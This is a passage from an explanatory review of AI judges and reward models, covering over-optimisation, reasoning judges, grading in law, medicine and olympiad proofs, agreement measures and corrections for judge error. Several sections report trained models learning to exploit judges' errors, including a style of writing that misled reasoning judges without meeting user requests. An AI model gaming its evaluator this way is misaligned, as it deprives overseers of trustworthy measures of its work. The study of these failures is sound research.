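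Suppose one in a hundred candidate plans leads to a blocked position that a chess judge overrates by ten pawns, and no other plan looks nearly as good to the judge. If a developer takes a single plan, the chance that it leads to a blocked position is 1%. If the judge chooses from ten plans, the chance that it chooses one leading to a blocked position is about 10%. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The judge is right about 99% of plans, but it becomes more likely to choose an overrated one as it compares more of them.

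Experiments show that when a weak judge chooses from more candidates, the quality of its choice can rise and then fall, or it can level off. Reddy and Karmakar had a judge choose short programs by their surface features, and measured quality by running the programs. With one candidate, the average quality was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of candidates grew, quality rose until about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the judge's own scores kept rising. Choosing by test results gave 0.83. In a larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

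Correlation is also an unreliable guide to how well real judges choose. When language models judged programs written by another model, their scores correlated at only about 0.12 with the test results, but when they picked from 32 candidates, their choices were 74% as good as a perfect judge's. They scored the whole range of programs poorly but recognised the best ones fairly well, which is all that best-of-N selection requires.

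Training exploits a judge's errors more than selection does. Selection can only exploit errors the judge makes on candidates the model already produces. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, so an error that affects one output in a hundred at first may later affect nearly all of them. This is called over-optimisation. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model, its judged score rose while its true score fell by 90%. When they regularly retrained the reward model on the actual results of a tenth of the outputs, the true score ended six times as high as with the fixed one. For a strategy game, the equivalent would be to play on from some of the trained model's latest positions and use the outcomes to correct the judge.

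### High marks from reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, tested whether a judge that reasons before giving its verdict is harder to exploit. The study used general requests to a chatbot, with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard. Smaller judges learned to imitate its marks, some with written reasoning and some without, and then supervised other models.

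Models trained by the judges without reasoning soon received nearly perfect marks from those judges, while their marks from the reference model rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Models trained by the reasoning judges received high marks from the reference model too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a way of writing that misled the judges without doing what the user had asked. The same way of writing also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred one small model's creative writing to a stronger competitor's in about 90% of comparisons.

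The reference standard in this experiment was also a language model, and the small judges had learned to reason as it did, so a model that learned to mislead the judges could also mislead the reference model. Using checkmate as the standard would avoid this problem, but an engine's evaluation can also be misled, as programs that learned to beat KataGo showed in Go.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown which one would train models that the reference model rated highly. Two reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference model. Of the two, only the judge that scored 85.9 trained models that eventually earned high marks from the reference model. That judge had learned from the reference model's written reasoning, while the other had learned only from its marks.

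### Why accuracy is not enough

A judge can also rank moves accurately and still train the player slowly. Suppose one judge scores three moves, listed from worst to best, as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them as 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which swaps the two best moves. The first judge ranks every pair correctly, but its rewards are so similar that training hardly changes the player. With the second judge, the player quickly learns to avoid the worst move.

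Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that however accurately a reward model ranks outputs, training with it is very slow if the outputs that the supervised model actually produces receive nearly equal rewards. A less accurate reward model that spreads those rewards more widely can give better results in the same time. Since the spread depends on which outputs the supervised model produces, the same reward model can work well for training one model and poorly for another. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, magnifies small differences but also magnifies random errors.

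In their review, Gupta and Joshi describe a checking program that was far more accurate than a standard one at recognising right answers in mathematics, but using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also describe a judge that worked through a checklist. It was less accurate than specialised reward models on a common test, yet it trained better models.

### Labelers no larger than the model

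A labeler no larger than the model it supervises can still improve that model, at least at summarizing. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with such a labeler, people preferred its summaries to those of the starting model in about two thirds of comparisons, nearly as often as with a much larger labeler. This suggests that a judge's skill limits training less strictly than the simple argument implies.

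This is good evidence that a labeler's verdicts can help train a model even when the labeler is no stronger than that model. Comparing two summaries is easier than writing a good one, and the starting model had learned from summaries written by internet users, which left a lot of room for improvement. A general-purpose labeler of the same size may well have learned more about good summaries than those examples conveyed.

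In 2024 Archit Sharma and colleagues examined a popular recipe in which a model first imitates answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trains on the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. They found that imitating GPT-4's answers from the start, without any feedback, worked better than the whole recipe. Much of the benefit that others had attributed to AI feedback arose because the initial answers were weak. The gains from feedback also varied a good deal with the model being trained and the choice of judge.

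The two findings are compatible. A labeler of equal size can help a model that can recognise better behaviour than it produces. Leela's network had this gap on the puzzles where it preferred a quiet move but rated the position after the sacrifice more highly. Once the model plays as well as the labeler can judge, the labeler can help little and still makes mistakes. A chess experiment could separate the two sources of improvement by training one copy of a player on the judge's own moves and another on its verdicts. If the first copy did as well as the second, the judge would have been more useful as a source of moves to learn from.

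## AI judges in law, medicine and other expert fields

An engine search or a solved endgame will usually expose a judge's mistake about a chess move. Legal arguments and treatment plans have no similar test, so researchers mostly check AI judges in these fields against human specialists. Specialists are expensive, so a typical study can afford to have them label only a few dozen cases, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

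### A Polish legal examination

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an examination. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters. The models could search a collection of statutes, commentaries and past rulings. They answered 50 multiple-choice questions and then wrote a judgment in a sample case. The official examining committee marked the judgments. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents, and its instructions included the correct legal analysis.

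The models did fairly well on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude answered 20 of 30 questions correctly before reaching a request limit. The committee had expected more than 90%. The written judgments were much worse, but GPT-4o did not detect this.

| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions (of 30): committee | GPT-4o | Total (of 100): committee | GPT-4o |
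|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three models against a pass mark of 50, whereas GPT-4o would have passed them all. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 had resolved a legal issue that the case did not raise. On style and language, the committee and GPT-4o differed by only one point out of ten for the two larger models. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked sound to them too at first glance.

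All four models are now badly outdated, and newer ones would probably write and grade better. The comparison also covers only three texts and one AI grader. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, which could have made it stricter, but its members denied this, and prejudice would not explain the invented articles.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), an AI judge also missed a difference that specialists saw. Lawyers rated legal answers in Bengali from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini clearly above those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the AI judge scored Gemini slightly higher, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

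### Measuring agreement with clinicians

Medicine has far more studies of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026. The judges in these studies assessed diagnoses, clinical notes, answers to medical questions and conversations with patients. Only some of the studies compared the judge with human experts in a way that the reviewers could set side by side:

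| Measure of agreement | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching verdicts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians consider 90% of answers safe, a judge that calls every answer safe will match them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. In one reviewed study, the judge matched the experts on 80% of items and had a kappa of only 0.59.

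Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but it does not measure whether a judge is too lenient. The three totals from the Polish examination have a correlation of about 0.80, which is above the median in the medical review, although GPT-4o passed every judgment that the committee failed. A correlation from three texts means little, but a large sample would not remove the problem. Uniform leniency does no harm when a judge only has to pick the better of two answers, but it matters a great deal when the judge decides whether an answer is good enough for a patient.

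Measured agreement also depends on whether the judge has to match at least one expert or the majority. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

Li and colleagues describe several ways in which medical judges go wrong. Some reward fluent language despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, or treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional competence. Others lack the medical knowledge to tell a patient's long-standing illnesses from new diagnoses. A judge from the same model family as the system it checks may have the same gaps in knowledge and so miss that system's errors. Judges also sometimes report flaws that are not in the answers they assess. Small changes in the prompt can make a judge stricter or more lenient, and in one study judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

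A judge can also do well on ordinary cases but badly on altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. An average over both kinds of concept would have hidden most of that weakness.

AI judges' errors often go in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four AI judges and human raters decide whether 50 responses showed appropriate uncertainty. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference on 16 responses and stricter on one. The other three judges also erred mostly towards leniency, so a vote among the four would not have corrected the error. Three of the human raters found 52%, 54% and 70% of the responses appropriate, so the size of the judges' error depends partly on which rater they are compared with.

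### Specialists and lay raters

Specialists are scarce, so it would help if ordinary users could check an AI judge instead. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared how specialists, ordinary users and AI judges rated the same answers. GPT-5.6 had written the answers, in the role of either a friend or a therapist, to people who described their troubles on Reddit. The raters looked for whether each answer soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame.

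A majority vote among the lay raters found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained specialists had both marked. The two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, came closer to the specialists. Their weighted kappas with the specialists' average rating for endorsement were 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. The specialists' kappa with each other was only 0.40, but this doesn't mean the judges are better than the specialists, because averaging two people's ratings removes some of each person's quirks.

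The lay raters also found the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend endorsed the user's account more often. Like the visible score in a strategy game, their helpfulness ratings are something anyone can read, but they leave out something specialists look for. Training a model only on such ratings would not discourage endorsement. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, and they did not measure whether it harms people in the long run.

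*Rating Roulette* (2025) found a similar gap for ratings of text quality. Agreement between experts and paid online raters was at most 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI judge that matches lay raters may therefore agree poorly with experts.

### Grading mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs offer a better test, because experts agree fairly well on what counts as an error. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors meant to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts then graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and differed by at most one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 AI models tested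 agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Automated graders are much better at ranking models than at marking single proofs, just as the chess program Crafty ranked world champions even though it often misjudged their moves. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an AI grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The AI grader's average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, but the paper recommends that people check individual grades.

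*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) shows that a grader can be accurate on average and still make systematic errors. Its grader scored 10.8% of solutions over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low, so the errors nearly balanced. But when a proof rested on a false general claim, the grader often treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the false claim invalidated the whole argument. A model trained with this grader would be rewarded for writing such proofs.

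The same grader had its highest error rate, 28.9%, on solutions by o3, the model it was based on, which suggests it favoured its own kind of reasoning. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested judges on university-level proofs and, after controlling for each proof's quality and difficulty, found that they hardly favoured their own model family. Their leniency varied much more between fields of mathematics, so a developer who tested a judge only on algebra would not know how strict it is in geometry.

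Mathematicians can avoid judges by writing a proof in a formal language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every step. That gives mathematics a nearly exact reference standard. Lawyers and doctors cannot do the same, because most of their disagreements concern facts, evidence and the meaning of words.

### Missing information and missing skill

A chess judge sees the whole board, but a judge in another field may not have the document that would reveal an error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant found three passages on the subject and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot.

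The researchers, from the company Hosho, then measured the effect on a larger set of claims that were supposed to agree with a source. They used three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, little better than a coin toss, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Showing a judge the source therefore added about 0.2, while choosing a better judge added only about 0.02.

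In this task, an error means a conflict with the source, so a judge without the source could hardly have done well. The result therefore does not show that information matters more than skill in general. The Polish grader had the correct legal analysis and still gave 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions where the committee gave none. In Freeciv, a small judge trained on replays recognised far more traps than frontier models did when given the same description of the game.

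A practitioner can test whether a judge lacks information or skill by giving it more material. If its verdicts don't improve, it probably lacks the skill to use what it has, and needs further training, a critic or a replacement.

Additional material helps a judge only if it is the right kind. On news summaries, a correct reference summary did not help a judge that could not see the article. When the judge could see the article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge may treat a harmless difference from the reference as an error. With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. In law or medicine, selecting the relevant parts of a case file may itself require an expert.

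Acting on the advice of an uninformed judge can be worse than having no judge. In one experiment, a model revised answers that had to meet a list of requirements, such as a word limit. When it used feedback from a judge that could not see the task, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the requirements lowered the share nearly as much. The share rose to 87% when the researchers only asked the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of its failures.

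### When experts disagree

Stronger engines and deeper searches tend to settle disagreements about chess because everyone accepts that the aim is to win. In law, however, experts may disagree about what makes an answer good. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

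People and models agreed well on two of the three questions. On the third, about when directors' actions bind a company, several candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case. The grading rules do not specify how serious this omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8.

Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, three fell between that range and the strict examiner, and one came close to the strict examiner's grades without consistently matching them. Three leading models had an overall agreement of 0.77 with one another (where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models had settled on one of two defensible readings, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they were more reliable graders. A developer who picks the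 judge that agrees best with a panel's average will tend to get the majority's reading and may never learn that there was another.

Sometimes experts differ simply because a comparison is hard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on the better report 58% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Suppose each expert independently sides with the prevailing opinion with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

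q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 58% when q is 0.7. A judge that always gave the prevailing opinion would then agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, so the AI judge's 68% was close to the best possible. But with only ten pairs, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

The same calculation would be misleading for the Thai essays, where the strict examiner consistently applied a different standard. More examiners would show how common each standard is, but the body that sets the examination has to decide which one is right. Medicine has similar conflicts, as when one treatment offers a longer life and another has fewer side effects. A judge needs to know what the patient wants before it can determine which treatment is better.

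### Testing a judge with a small expert sample

A practitioner with no answer key can learn a good deal about a judge from a few hundred cases labeled by specialists. Two specialists should label each case independently, without seeing the judge's verdict and, if possible, without knowing who wrote the answer. Their rate of agreement shows how much to expect of the judge. A third specialist can settle their disagreements, as in *QEDBENCH*. The graders there also gave full marks to valid proofs that differed from the reference solution.

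A random sample will contain few answers that look good but turn out badly, the counterpart of trap pairs in a strategy game, so the practitioner has to add more. Chi and colleagues picked extra responses that one of their AI judges had rated high on endorsement, but this method can miss cases that the judge fails to recognize. Ospanov and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors in correct solutions. A lawyer could do the same by taking a sound memo and replacing the decisive article with one that does not apply. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so it is best to use both.

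The practitioner should report the judge's error rates on these cases separately and check that there are enough cases for the rates to be reliable. The lay raters in the emotional-support study found 18 of 30 instances (60%), but with so few instances the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If they had found 60 of 100, the range would be about 50% to 69%.

Running a judge again on the same cases takes little effort, but it tests only consistency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human raters' scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, also warn against treating agreement with people as sufficient, since the human labels may not measure what researchers think they do. For example, in a widely used set of ratings for summaries, the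 original raters had a definition of "fluency", but later researchers gave AI judges different definitions, or none, and still compared the judges' scores with the original ratings.

### Waiting for outcomes

Researchers can also test an AI judge against outcomes instead of expert opinion. Chehbouni and colleagues use the term predictive validity for how well a measurement predicts something else that ought to depend on it. A judge of legal advice would have predictive validity if clients who followed the advice it rated highly later won more of their disputes.

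Such evidence takes months or years to arrive, by which time the law or the medical guidelines may have changed. It is also noisier than the evidence from games. Liu and colleagues could replay each Freeciv position eight times, but a patient receives one treatment, and nobody sees how an alternative would have gone. Doctors also give riskier treatments to sicker patients, so the right plan for them can have a worse average result than a plan for healthier people. A practitioner would need to compare similar patients, or assign treatments at random where that is ethical.

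Li and colleagues recommend an intermediate step called silent mode, in which the judge assesses real cases as they come in but clinicians do not see its verdicts. The judge therefore cannot influence care, and the practitioner can store its verdicts and compare them with later events. Most of the evidence in their review comes from archived cases instead.

### Correcting an estimate for the judge's errors

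Once its error rates are known, even a poor judge can help estimate how often a model fails. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of answers that people have labeled with a much larger set that only the judge has labeled. Let c be the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

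share flagged = c × failure rate + f × (1 − failure rate)

and therefore

failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Its denominator is the judge's Youden index, so it doesn't work for a judge that does no better than chance.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes 10,000 legal memos and a judge flags 14% of them. In a sample labeled by lawyers, the same judge flagged 50 of 100 faulty memos and 10 of 200 sound ones, so its catch rate c is 0.50 and its false-alarm rate f is 0.05. The estimated failure rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 20%, or about 2,000 faulty memos, although the judge flagged only 1,400, some of them wrongly.

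The estimate depends on how accurately the labeled sample measures c and f. A judge that catches 50 of 100 faulty memos could have a true c anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.60. Even if f is exactly right, the failure rate could then be anywhere from 26% to 16%. Shen and colleagues reduce this instability by estimating all three quantities together and keeping c and f within ranges that the labeled sample makes plausible. Their method introduces a small bias when those ranges are wrong.

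A change in the kind of mistakes the system makes does more damage. Suppose that half of the faulty memos contain obvious faults, of which the judge flags 80%, and the other half look sound, of which it flags 20%. Together these give the c of 0.50 in the example. Now suppose the system changes so that 20% of its memos are still faulty but all the faulty ones look sound. The judge will flag 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 8% of the memos, and the old correction will turn this into a failure rate of about 7%, roughly a third of the true rate.

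The correction is less vulnerable to such shifts if the practitioner estimates error rates separately for different groups of cases. The cases have to be grouped by something visible beforehand, such as how polished a memo looks, because nobody knows yet which ones are faulty. Shen and colleagues group them by the judge's confidence and estimate c and f within each group. In their tests, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative method. After any change to the supervised model, the practitioner still needs some new expert labels to check that the rates hold.

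The correction gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, which can help a developer decide whether a system is reliable enough to release. It does not identify which memos the judge got wrong, so a model trained on the judge's verdicts still receives every mistaken one.
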